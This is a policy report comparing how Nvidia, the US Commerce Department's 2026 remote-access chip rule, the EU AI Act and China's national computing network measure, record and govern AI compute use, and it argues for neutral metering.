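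Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board. A week before announcing that arrangement, the company had said the officer would report to a board committee. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, called the role "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". In her June letter, Warren asked whether Nvidia's board had used external auditors to evaluate the company's export compliance. An outside audit would be a better test of independence than an executive's title.

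But Nvidia also has reasons to be strict. Violations could bring fines and criminal penalties, and a government that distrusts Nvidia could block far more sales than the company would gain from a few smugglers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, has cut its list of pre-approved Asian buyers by half. Nvidia has also reportedly told cloud providers that Chinese customers may take up no more than 49% of their computing services. If so, it has begun to influence who may use compute as well as where the chips are.

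These incentives concern the diversion of chips more than how much computing the chips do. Nvidia has less of an obvious reason than a cloud provider to understate the size of a customer's training run, because it has already sold the chips. But it still has a stake in how compute is regulated, because it runs a cloud service, DGX Cloud, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and any rule that reduced demand for compute would reduce its sales.

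Other countries have a different objection, which is that Nvidia answers to the US government. Huang told the Senate committee that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully", the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). A neocloud in Malaysia must now install a tool whose stated purpose is to support audits by a US agency. Malaysia has its own interest in the information, and its trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Nvidia could give Malaysian regulators the same access as BIS, but it has announced no such arrangement.

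### Who holds the keys and receives the data

Nvidia currently controls almost every step of the identity check. It certifies the keys in the chips, sets the measurements a chip should produce and runs the service that checks them. It can also sign a customer's inventory report with its own certificate. The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia's system, but not that the customer enrolled every chip it owns. Anyone can inspect the agent's code, but an outsider still has to trust Nvidia's check of the chip.

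Accounts differ on who receives the data. TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". Nvidia says that every agent sends telemetry to a cloud service Nvidia manages, and that it will gather anonymous data on faults across all users. Both accounts could be accurate if Nvidia hosts the records but customers decide who may view them. Even then, customers outside the United States would be storing detailed records of their operations with a US company, and US authorities might be able to compel that company to hand them over.

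Usage receipts could reduce this dependence. A customer could keep its signed receipts and give them directly to its own regulator, which would need only Nvidia's public certificates to check the signatures. Nvidia would still have designed the counter and certified the keys, so the regulator would need a way to test the hardware independently.

Control of the signing keys matters more when chips enforce usage limits, because whoever can authorise a new limit can decide how much compute a customer may use. If each new limit required signatures from several parties, such as the chipmaker, the host country and an international body, no single party could cut off a data centre by issuing one. But if chips needed regular extensions to keep running, any party whose signature was essential could stop them by refusing to sign.

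## Governments as collectors of usage data: the United States and the EU

The case for public operation rests largely on a government's power to order companies to report their compute use, within constitutional limits on monitoring, and to prosecute those that lie. A cloud provider can measure usage on its own machines and a chipmaker can attach conditions to a sale, but neither can force an unwilling company to disclose its records.

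The Megaspeed investigation shows how a government's powers differ from a chip seller's. Nvidia's strongest sanction was to stop selling to Megaspeed, whereas US officials interviewed the company's then chief executive, Alice Huang, and the Department of Justice later led a criminal investigation, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). But a government's own powers mostly end at its borders, and US officials inspected Megaspeed's site together with Singaporean officials.

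A government can also combine figures from different companies. Suppose a developer rents 400 H100s from each of three cloud providers. Each provider knows only about the chips it rents out, and only someone with reports from all three can see that the developer has 1,200. Competing providers have little reason to show each other their customer lists, but a government can require all of them to report in the same format.

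Governments also answer to voters and courts for the limits they set. Citizens can help vote out lawmakers whose laws they dislike, while customers who dislike Google's terms can complain or leave. This argument is weaker when a rule applies abroad, because a data-centre company in Malaysia has no vote in the United States.

Governments have conflicting interests too. A government might be lenient with a cloud customer to protect a trade truce, just as a cloud provider might be to protect its income. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

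### Earlier US attempts

The United States first tried to collect compute data directly under Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model, and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters' location and capacity. The initial threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

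The order also called for rules that would make US cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models. These rules were still drafts when Trump revoked the order. Ten days later, *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) still described the know-your-customer requirements as a draft.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in the last days of the Biden administration, would have controlled the supply of chips instead of asking developers about their training. It created a worldwide licence requirement, capped the computing capacity that some data-centre operators could install in each country, and limited where the largest operators could place theirs. Eighteen close allies faced no restrictions. Elsewhere, a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, an amount the White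 House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

Industry immediately attacked the rule. Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "regulatory morass" and said the government had drafted it in secret, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions*. Oracle, which runs a large cloud business, accused the government of "extreme regulatory overreach". The Biden administration pointed to the exemptions for allies and small orders.

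The Trump administration sided with the critics. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

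Meanwhile, the market for renting chips to Chinese developers grew. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to an article on the new rule in the National Law Review (2026).

### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such access is highly probable.

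These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported, so a Chinese company can rent the same capacity in Texas without triggering it.

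A server maker that wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan must first find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use, and the server maker must either resolve the doubt or get a licence before going ahead with the sale.

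The check also has to cover work done for others. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a Japanese company counts towards the limit if it rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company or supplies models to a Chinese company.

Suppose the server maker finds that a Chinese company will rent 600 of the chips. Those chips total 9.5 million TPP, so the sale needs no licence under this part of the rule. The server maker must still warn the data centre that it will need a licence if access by Chinese or other listed companies later exceeds the limit, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

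A year later, the Chinese company asks for 300 more chips, which would bring the total to 14.2 million TPP. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer of the hardware, even though the chips stay in their racks, and the data centre must get a licence first. The requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

The data centre could not avoid the limit by putting the extra 300 chips in a second building that shares work with the first. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link two sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese and other listed customers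 from the rest.

However, the rule does not add together capacity at sites that are not linked. A Chinese developer with 400 H100s at each of three independent providers would have 19 million TPP in total but only 6.3 million at each. Unless the sites counted as linked, none would exceed the limit. Under the rule, the government therefore makes little use of its ability to combine figures from different firms.

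It is also not entirely clear whether the limit applies to each company's access at a site or to all listed companies' access combined. WilmerHale describes it as applying to the access that listed "companies" receive there, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to access by a single company. A data centre with two Chinese customers who rent 400 H100s each would need a licence only if their access is counted together.

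Data centres that already provided "significant" compute to listed companies before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define "significant" here, although BIS presumably means the 12 million TPP limit. It also notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition from which these licences would exempt a data centre.

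There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content for companies such as online shops and social media platforms. A data centre can provide more than 12 million TPP for such a system without triggering the licence requirement, as long as the system does nothing else and BIS receives a report of the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

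Metering alone cannot police this exception, because the TPP is the same whether a Chinese company is ranking videos or training a language model.

### The limit in chips and operations

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five of its GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive in a year without a licence.

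Because the limit applies to capacity, the work that a company can do below it depends on how long and how hard it runs the chips. At 40% utilisation for a year, or 31,536,000 seconds, the standard formula gives

**758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

This is just under the EU's threshold for its strictest class of models, and about a tenth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110. A company that stayed at the US limit would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. These totals assume 16-bit arithmetic and would roughly double at 8 bits.

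A capacity limit is relatively easy to apply, since the data centre operator only has to know how many chips of each type a customer can use and doesn't have to estimate how heavily the customer uses them. But it treats a company with 800 idle H100s more strictly than one that keeps 700 busy all year.

### Who counts and who checks

BIS defines the unit, sets the limit and grants the licences, while private companies do the counting. Data centres must work out who owns each customer and how much capacity it can use. Suppliers must obtain information about those checks and be able to give it to BIS.

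BIS regularly receives reports on chip shipments, but not on who uses the chips or how much compute they use. The rule requires a separate licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be stops on a smuggling route. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports every month. According to the National Law Review (2026), these reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

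BIS also has limited means to check what companies tell it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act* assesses a bill that would give the agency explicit power over remote access. It estimates that BIS would need seven full-time employees to finish the regulations, process applications and find unlicensed exporters, and puts the cost at $9 million over 2025–2030. Seven people could not examine the records of many data centres, so BIS would have to rely on suppliers and data centres to be honest and investigate only the few that look suspicious.

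Its computer systems are another obstacle, because a government with the legal power to combine records may still lack the software to do it. CyberScoop's *House lawmakers seek better tech for Commerce in fight against foreign powers* reports that two members of the House, Jason Crow and Tom Kean, reintroduced a bill to spend $25 million a year on replacing these systems. The new system would combine data from other agencies, foreign partners and industry, and flag shell companies and evasive trade patterns.

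BIS has strong sanctions. It can refuse a licence or write to a company to impose a licence requirement on specific sales. The Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These powers don't give the government an independent reading of usage. A January 2026 BIS rule on chip sales to China brings in independent testing laboratories, but the November rule has no comparable check on the data centre's count.

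### The dispute over legal authority

BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A company that rents computing power receives none of these. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and cloud companies based their compliance on that advice for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

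A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would authorise BIS to regulate remote access in its own right, with power to issue licences and impose penalties. BIS supported the bill, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. But it stalled in the Senate, where it had been pending for more than ten months when BIS issued its rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

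This history is awkward for BIS because it backed a bill that would have given it a power, did not get that power, and then issued a rule that does much of what the bill would have allowed. The Congressional Budget Office had also written that BIS was not authorised to license or penalise remote access under its existing regulations. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

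The government answers that it is still regulating hardware. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which already restrict who may receive advanced chips and for what purpose. The argument is convincing when a supplier is about to ship chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies, but weaker for chips that an operator installed years ago, because the only new event is a rental contract.

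BIS also claims that many earlier rentals were already illegal. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China or another listed country. BIS now says this phrase always covered exports on behalf of a company that remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's total compute. It tells companies that exported without a required licence to report themselves.

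Many data-centre companies had understood the law differently. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes May 2025 guidance that treated training models for Chinese companies in overseas data centres as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. It is odd that BIS called such rentals a warning sign if every large rental was already illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about past deployments "contestable".

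The 50% test and the 12 million TPP limit can also produce opposite results. If a Chinese company rents 510 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, it has more than half of the compute but only about 8 million TPP. If it rents 2,000 of 10,000, it has a fifth of the compute but nearly 32 million TPP. An operator therefore has to track both how much compute the customer rents and what share of the site that is. Nvidia's reported 49% cap on Chinese customers would keep a data centre below the 50% threshold, but not necessarily below the TPP limit.

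### Industry objections and the government's reply

For data centres, the most immediate objection is legal risk. Nvidia has warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could make both them and Nvidia liable for serving Chinese clients, Tom's Hardware reports, citing CNBC. A supplier can be penalised under the act for what its customer's customer does, so some suppliers may refuse sales that would have been legal.

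The Congressional Budget Office estimated that compliance costs and lost revenue from the bill would exceed $206 million, the level at which US law treats a mandate on private companies as significant. BIS is accepting comments on its own rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies how high the threshold is set and how BIS adds up linked sites as key issues for companies to raise. Companies must comply in the meantime because the rule is already in effect.

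A broader objection is that the rule helps the Chinese chip industry. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said the rule would raise costs for Chinese AI companies and slow their innovation, but that Chinese chipmakers "have the whole Chinese market". Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, said Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and domestic producers have not kept up with demand, though he thought this could change from 2027.

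The government justifies these costs on security grounds. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it says large amounts of compute could help adversaries develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or upset the military balance. BIS (2026) also says in its announcement of the rule that it wants to promote American technology for legitimate commercial use. The exception for recommender systems and the possibility of a licence are consistent with that aim. How much business continues will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

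### The EU's reliance on developers

The EU AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models responsible for counting the compute used to train them. If the total for a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

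The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer is well placed to add up the work done on every cluster it owned or rented. A developer that splits a training run among three unconnected cloud providers still has to report one total to the Commission, whereas the US limit would apply to each site separately.

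But the developer also has the most to gain from a low figure. The Commission's 30% margin lets a developer near the threshold choose assumptions that keep its model below it. The Commission can challenge the calculation, but the procedure does not require the cloud provider to confirm the number. Billing records would offer a simple test. If a developer reported 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP but its providers had billed it for enough H100-hours to perform three times as much, it would have to explain the difference.

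The two systems divide the roles as follows:

| Role | US remote-access rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the unit and limit | BIS: 12 million TPP of available capacity | EU law: 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute |
| Takes the reading | Data centre | Developer |
| Keeps the record | Data centre and hardware supplier | Developer |
| Checks the record | Supplier before a sale, BIS if it investigates | Commission |
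| Acts on the record | BIS, through licences and penalties | Commission, through extra duties and fines |

The same cluster can therefore stay within one limit while exceeding the other. A Chinese developer that rented 757 H100s abroad could run them indefinitely without exceeding 12 million TPP. If it used them at 40% utilisation to train a single model for the European market, it would pass the EU threshold after about 387 days.

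## Government as router: China's national computing network

China's government is building a national network that registers computing capacity under a common scheme and helps send jobs to that capacity. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published the design in May 2025 in *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting the country's computing power. The US and EU governments set limits on compute and collect some reports about it, but neither chooses which data centre runs a job.

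Demand for compute in China is highest in the east, where land and electricity are expensive, while the west has plenty of both. In 2022 the government launched the East Data, West Computing programme, with eight national computing hubs, so that western data centres could take on eastern work. But new data centres did not always find customers. In *九章云极董事长方磊* (Wang and Yang, 2026), Xia Lixue, who runs the AI infrastructure company Infinigence, says that average utilisation at China's AI computing centres is below 60%, even though other users cannot get enough compute.

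### National, regional and industry nodes

In February 2026 the ministry invited applications to build a system it calls "1+M+N" (Li, 2026). The 1 is a national node, which was already running. It allocates identifiers, monitors the network and publishes market information. The M are regional nodes, which register local suppliers and dispatch work. The N are industry nodes, which each connect to a regional node and match supply and demand within a sector such as finance.

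The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatisation's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026) explains that all nodes get their identifiers from the national node, connect through the same interfaces, and follow the same procedures for trading and dispatch. A data centre in Guizhou, in the southwest, could then register once and serve a customer in Shanghai without building a special connection.

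*国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), the ministry's construction plan, lists six core systems for the nodes. One is a storefront where suppliers register and users buy compute. The others assign identifiers, connect suppliers' machines, recommend suppliers and data routes, monitor operations, and provide security.

### What an identifier records

An identifier is a code that, under the action plan, records a computing resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. In *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, compares identifiers to web addresses. A scheduler would use an identifier to find a suitable machine and a network path to it, much as a browser uses an address to find a page.

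Data on how much anyone uses the resource comes through a gateway, not from the identifier. The gateway connects the supplier's machines to the platform, translates between their systems and passes on live operating data. The number of identifiers is also a poor guide to the number of chips, because software containers and programming interfaces can have them too.

Suppliers need an identifier to join the network and sell through its market. The Shanghai notice does not forbid them to rent out unregistered machines, but those that stay out lose access to the platform's customers. This matters most to little-known suppliers. Lü Xiaochen, who manages a computing centre in the mountains of Hubei province, said that customers used to be hard to find and that joining the network would make his centre easier to discover (Zhao, 2026, *湖北搭建国家算力互联互通“立交桥”*).

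### Measuring use and matching jobs

Under the action plan, regional and industry platforms should provide usage statistics, as well as services for finding capacity, checking its status and matching it with users. The plan also calls for common rules on measurement, pricing and trading, and supports third-party assessments of whether trades are trustworthy.

The network's standard unit is the card-hour, another name for the accelerator-hour. It is especially rough for a country whose computing centres use more than ten kinds of AI chip. Li reports that use of public AI computing services had reached 1.407 billion card-hours by December 2025. That equals about 160,000 chips running constantly for a year, but Li doesn't say what period the total covers or which types of chip were used.

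DataCanvas, a Chinese cloud company, charges for the amount of computing instead of time. One unit costs 18 yuan and equals 312 trillion operations per second for one hour, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fang Lei, the company's chairman, told Wang and Yang that most customers other than foundation model developers struggle to use more than 20% of their GPU capacity in any one application, so under hourly billing they pay mostly for idle time.

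CAICT explains that customers of Hubei's platform can rent particular machines or submit a job and let the platform place it. For submitted jobs, the scheduler searches the connected sites and can optimise for cost, completion time, security, network delay or renewable electricity. Some jobs may also take priority over others. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data-infrastructure standards, said remote surgery would use the equivalent of an emergency lane, while model training could wait (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*).

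A supplier can let a platform monitor its machines without letting the platform assign work to all of them. In Sichuan, China Mobile first gave its machines identifiers and installed gateways so that the provincial platform could monitor them. It then marked which machines were available for dispatch, and later began selling capacity through a joint online marketplace. CAICT reports that China Mobile connected more than 540 petaflops (540 × 10¹⁵ operations per second), roughly the peak speed of 550 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations. The marketplace offered more than 20 types of product and had just over ten customers.

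### One supplier in Shanghai

In June 2026 Shanghai invited companies to join two platforms, one that monitors and dispatches the city's compute and another that connects the wider Yangtze River Delta. The Shanghai Data Bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) shows what joining would involve for a local data-centre company with spare AI chips.

The company had until 15 June to apply as a supplier. It had to be in good financial and legal standing, show that it could build and run computing infrastructure, and normally commit to at least a year. It also had to promise to connect its machines, report data and provide a stable service. Officials would review its resources, technical ability and plans, then publish the names of the companies they accepted.

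Once accepted, the company would add its machines to the platform's dispatch system and report their type and capacity. Customers in Shanghai would rent compute or use models through the platform, and the company would run their jobs. In return, the city would introduce the company to customers and, depending on the company's results, might offer it money or other support.

The notice gives type and capacity only as examples of the data a supplier must report, so it is unclear whether the supplier must also report how many hours each customer used. The applicant is responsible for the truth of its application, but the notice describes no inspections of later reports. It also doesn't explain how the platform would choose between two suitable suppliers or whether a supplier could refuse a job.

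A supplier can stay out if it does not want to share its data, and the main consequence is lost business and support. The rules are stricter for companies that run dispatch platforms. CAICT says Shanghai requires them to register their service with the authorities as a new type of business, and closely supervises operational security.

### What the state runs and what companies run

The ministry describes its plan as "market-led, government-promoted". At a June 2026 press conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said market forces would play the decisive role in building the wider national computing network.

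The state sets the standards, selects the nodes and controls the supply of identifiers. Local authorities for telecoms and industry apply jointly for a regional node, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】工信部：建設國家算力互聯互通節點，構建國家算力體系* (2026). Companies supply much of the capacity and can also build and run nodes. In Shanghai, the builder of an industry node must have at least 50 million yuan in registered capital, and the operator must hold a telecoms licence unless it is a public institution.

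But many of the companies belong to the state. The provincial branches of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom will run Guizhou's node jointly with Guizhou Power Grid, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). The three telecoms companies also sell cloud computing, so they could be directing customers to suppliers they compete with. A cloud provider that measures its own AI models has a similar conflict of interest. Detailed operating rules for regional nodes could address the problem, but the government had not issued any by mid-October 2026, according to Zhao.

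### Public compute and private clouds

The action plan applies to "public" compute but does not define the term. It most likely means capacity that a company offers to outside customers. Chips that Alibaba rents out through its cloud would then qualify, but chips it reserves for training its own models would not. Public does not seem to mean government-owned, because one of the plan's targets is to connect the public compute of China's leading computing companies. CAICT also defines AI computing services to include resources that users can trade and dispatch, whoever owns the facilities.

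Large private clouds may have little reason to offer more. Tang Daosheng, head of Tencent's cloud business, told Wang and Yang that Tencent has never had quite enough computing infrastructure. He mentioned the national clusters and network separately from Tencent's efforts to use its own capacity better.

By the end of September 2026, the national platform had issued 11.98 million identifiers and connected 362 EFLOPS of capacity (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second), according to World Journal's *算力互聯網大會武漢開幕 聚焦中國算力產業高速增長* (2026). China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the time, so the platform had connected at most about 14% of it, and less if the 362 EFLOPS included conventional computing. The total doesn't show how much capacity came from large private clouds or any other type of owner.

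The government counts far more capacity than this network can direct. In January 2025, the commission's *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) told operators in Shanghai to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks, or about 250 kilowatts, on the China Computing Power Platform, a separate national system. It made no exception for centres that serve only their owner. A year later, MIIT called for automated monitoring of all 31 provincial-level regions and key computing companies by the end of 2026, according to *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (Wang and Sun, 2026).

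*First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the platform aims to create a "neutral" environment for buyers and sellers. But its founders include central and local governments, state-owned companies and private investors, and some of these founders may have a stake in the capacity the platform counts.

Researchers at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen run another monitoring system, which shows where capacity is and how busy it is. Wang and Wu reported in June 2026 that it covered 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72% of the national total for AI. These systems are easy to confuse with one another and with the national supercomputing internet, which connects supercomputing and AI centres:

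| System | Main function | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection nodes | Register capacity and direct work to it | 362 EFLOPS in September 2026 |
| China Computing Power Platform | Keeps a national count of capacity | All 31 provincial-level regions due by the end of 2026 |
| Pengcheng monitoring system | Shows location, load and utilisation | 1,370 EFLOPS in June 2026 |
| National supercomputing internet | Sells and schedules time at member centres | More than 30 main centres in August 2025 |

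### Progress towards the targets

The ministry aimed to have fairly complete standards, identifiers and rules by the end of 2026, along with working national, regional and industry platforms. The platforms would connect the public compute of leading companies and send work between owners, regions and types of chip. The ministry wants to have largely finished connecting public compute nationwide by 2028.

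Much of the regional network dates from late 2026. The ministry named 17 provincial-level regions as nodes on 28 August, according to JRJ's *北京等17个省（自治区、直辖市）入选国家算力互联互通区域节点* (2026). Hubei's node opened on 18 November. The first industry nodes were due to appear at a conference in Wuhan that week, according to NBD's *国家算力互联互通区域（湖北）节点即将启动* (2026).

Connected capacity has grown quickly. CAICT's April 2026 report put it at more than 100 EFLOPS, and the figure for September was 362 EFLOPS. But these figures measure how much computing the platform has registered, not how much work it has placed. Progress towards the 2028 target is also hard to judge without an official figure for total public compute.

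### Claims of higher utilisation

The most specific reported results come from the supercomputing internet, which the ministry plans to align with the common standards. In 2024 it dispatched about 10 billion core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for one hour), and utilisation at its member centres rose by an average of 40%, according to Huanqiu's *算得快更要用得好 全国一体化算力网建设提速* (2025).

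Huanqiu gives no source or method for the 40% figure. The rise could be relative or in percentage points, so a centre that had been busy 30% of the time could have become busy 42% or 70% of the time. Huanqiu also does not compare these centres with ones that had not joined. Demand for AI was growing rapidly, so utilisation might have risen anyway.

The network has since grown much larger. Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026) reports that a new centre in Zhengzhou can offer more than 100,000 AI chips to outside users and will coordinate scheduling.

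There is also some evidence that work moves between regions. CAICT describes a start-up that used Shenzhen's dispatch platform to train a model on machines in Guizhou. The case shows that long-distance routing can work, but not that it saved money or that the start-up needed the platform to rent the machines.

### Should the platform or the user combine capacity?

Officials often compare the network with public utilities. In *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平*, MIIT's Information and Communications Administration (2025) says the network should make computing as convenient to use as water and electricity. This aim is reasonable for people who use finished AI models, since they rarely care which data centre runs the model. But computing is less interchangeable than electricity, because a program written for one kind of chip may not run on another without expensive changes. Xia points out that the network moves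 jobs, data and results, not computing power itself.

Tang calls matching jobs to machines "a very complex optimisation problem". A job may need fast chips at one stage and fast storage at the next, and scheduling across different kinds of chip is especially difficult. The data may also be in the south while the free chips are in the north. Sending a petabyte over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours at full speed. Tang agrees that dispatch matters when compute is scarce, but he advises companies to make better use of what they already have.

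Distance is a bigger problem when several sites train one model together, because their chips have to exchange data throughout the run. CAICT reports that China Telecom and Huawei cut the delay to 1.1 milliseconds in a trial over roughly 100 kilometres. Light in fibre needs about 1 millisecond to travel that distance and back, so better equipment could do little to shorten the delay further. Between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, the delay would be at least ten times as long. A platform can therefore send a whole job to a distant site much more easily than it can split one between distant sites.

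Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national research centre for high-performance computers, told Huanqiu that the commercial problems could be harder to solve than the technical ones, because computing centres have different owners, operators and business models. Even if a technical standard makes two centres' machines compatible, their owners still have to agree on prices and on who gets a customer.

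Fang would let customers combine capacity themselves. A developer could buy some compute from DataCanvas and some from a competitor, connect the two over a fast link, and use its own software to divide the work. Fang argues that users should make these choices because they care most about the cost of computing, and that competition between suppliers brings prices down. The state would provide the network that makes this possible. He says that two years ago a connection of 100 gigabits per second between Jinan and Beijing could cost more than 1 million yuan a year, and that it now costs 200,000–300,000 yuan.

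Fang has a commercial interest in this arrangement, since it would help DataCanvas win part of an order too large for it to fill alone. The idea works best for large developers, which have the engineers to build a scheduler and spend enough on compute to justify building one. A small company with an occasional job would probably still want a platform to choose a site for it. The government could support both kinds of company by maintaining the register and the common standards without requiring anyone to use its scheduler.

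## The case for a neutral body

A neutral body neither owns nor has a financial stake in the parties it measures. The argument for having it run the metering is that every other candidate gains or loses from the measurements, whether through its own AI models, chip sales or trade relations.

Neutral metering matters more for regulation than for billing, because customers have their own reasons to check a bill. When a reading determines whether a developer faces the EU's strictest duties or a data centre needs a US licence, the provider and the customer may both prefer a low figure. The people a false figure would harm, such as rival developers and the public, never see the records.

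The compute figure can come out too low even if nobody lies. Near the EU threshold, as in the earlier example of 10,000 H100s, a small change in the assumed utilisation can put a model above or below the line. Penalties for false reporting do little to prevent a biased choice between two defensible numbers, but a measurer with no stake in the result has no reason to prefer either.

Rival companies might also give a neutral body information that they would not give each other. Avellar and Grunewald think their provisioning audit would probably need a platform where cloud providers share information, because a customer could otherwise split its work among several providers. Banks already share signs of fraud in a similar way. Cloud providers may be more willing to use such a platform if its operator sells no cloud services.

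### A legal test of neutrality

US export law already has a test for independence, though it applies to a narrower task. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review of licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau, where BIS would otherwise presume a refusal. One condition is that an outside laboratory tests every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must:

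- have no ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the final recipient or any other party to the sale;
- gain nothing from the export except its testing fee;
- have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and be free of control by companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo;
- have the expertise to confirm the exporter's technical claims.

The laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip, but it chooses the sample itself, so an exporter can't hand over only the chips that will pass. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that rely on that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

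These laboratories confirm a chip's total processing performance, the speed of its memory and of its connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in its package. They don't check how the chip is used in China. For that, BIS relies on the exporter, which must submit a list of certain intended remote users and the recipient's description of its own customer checks.

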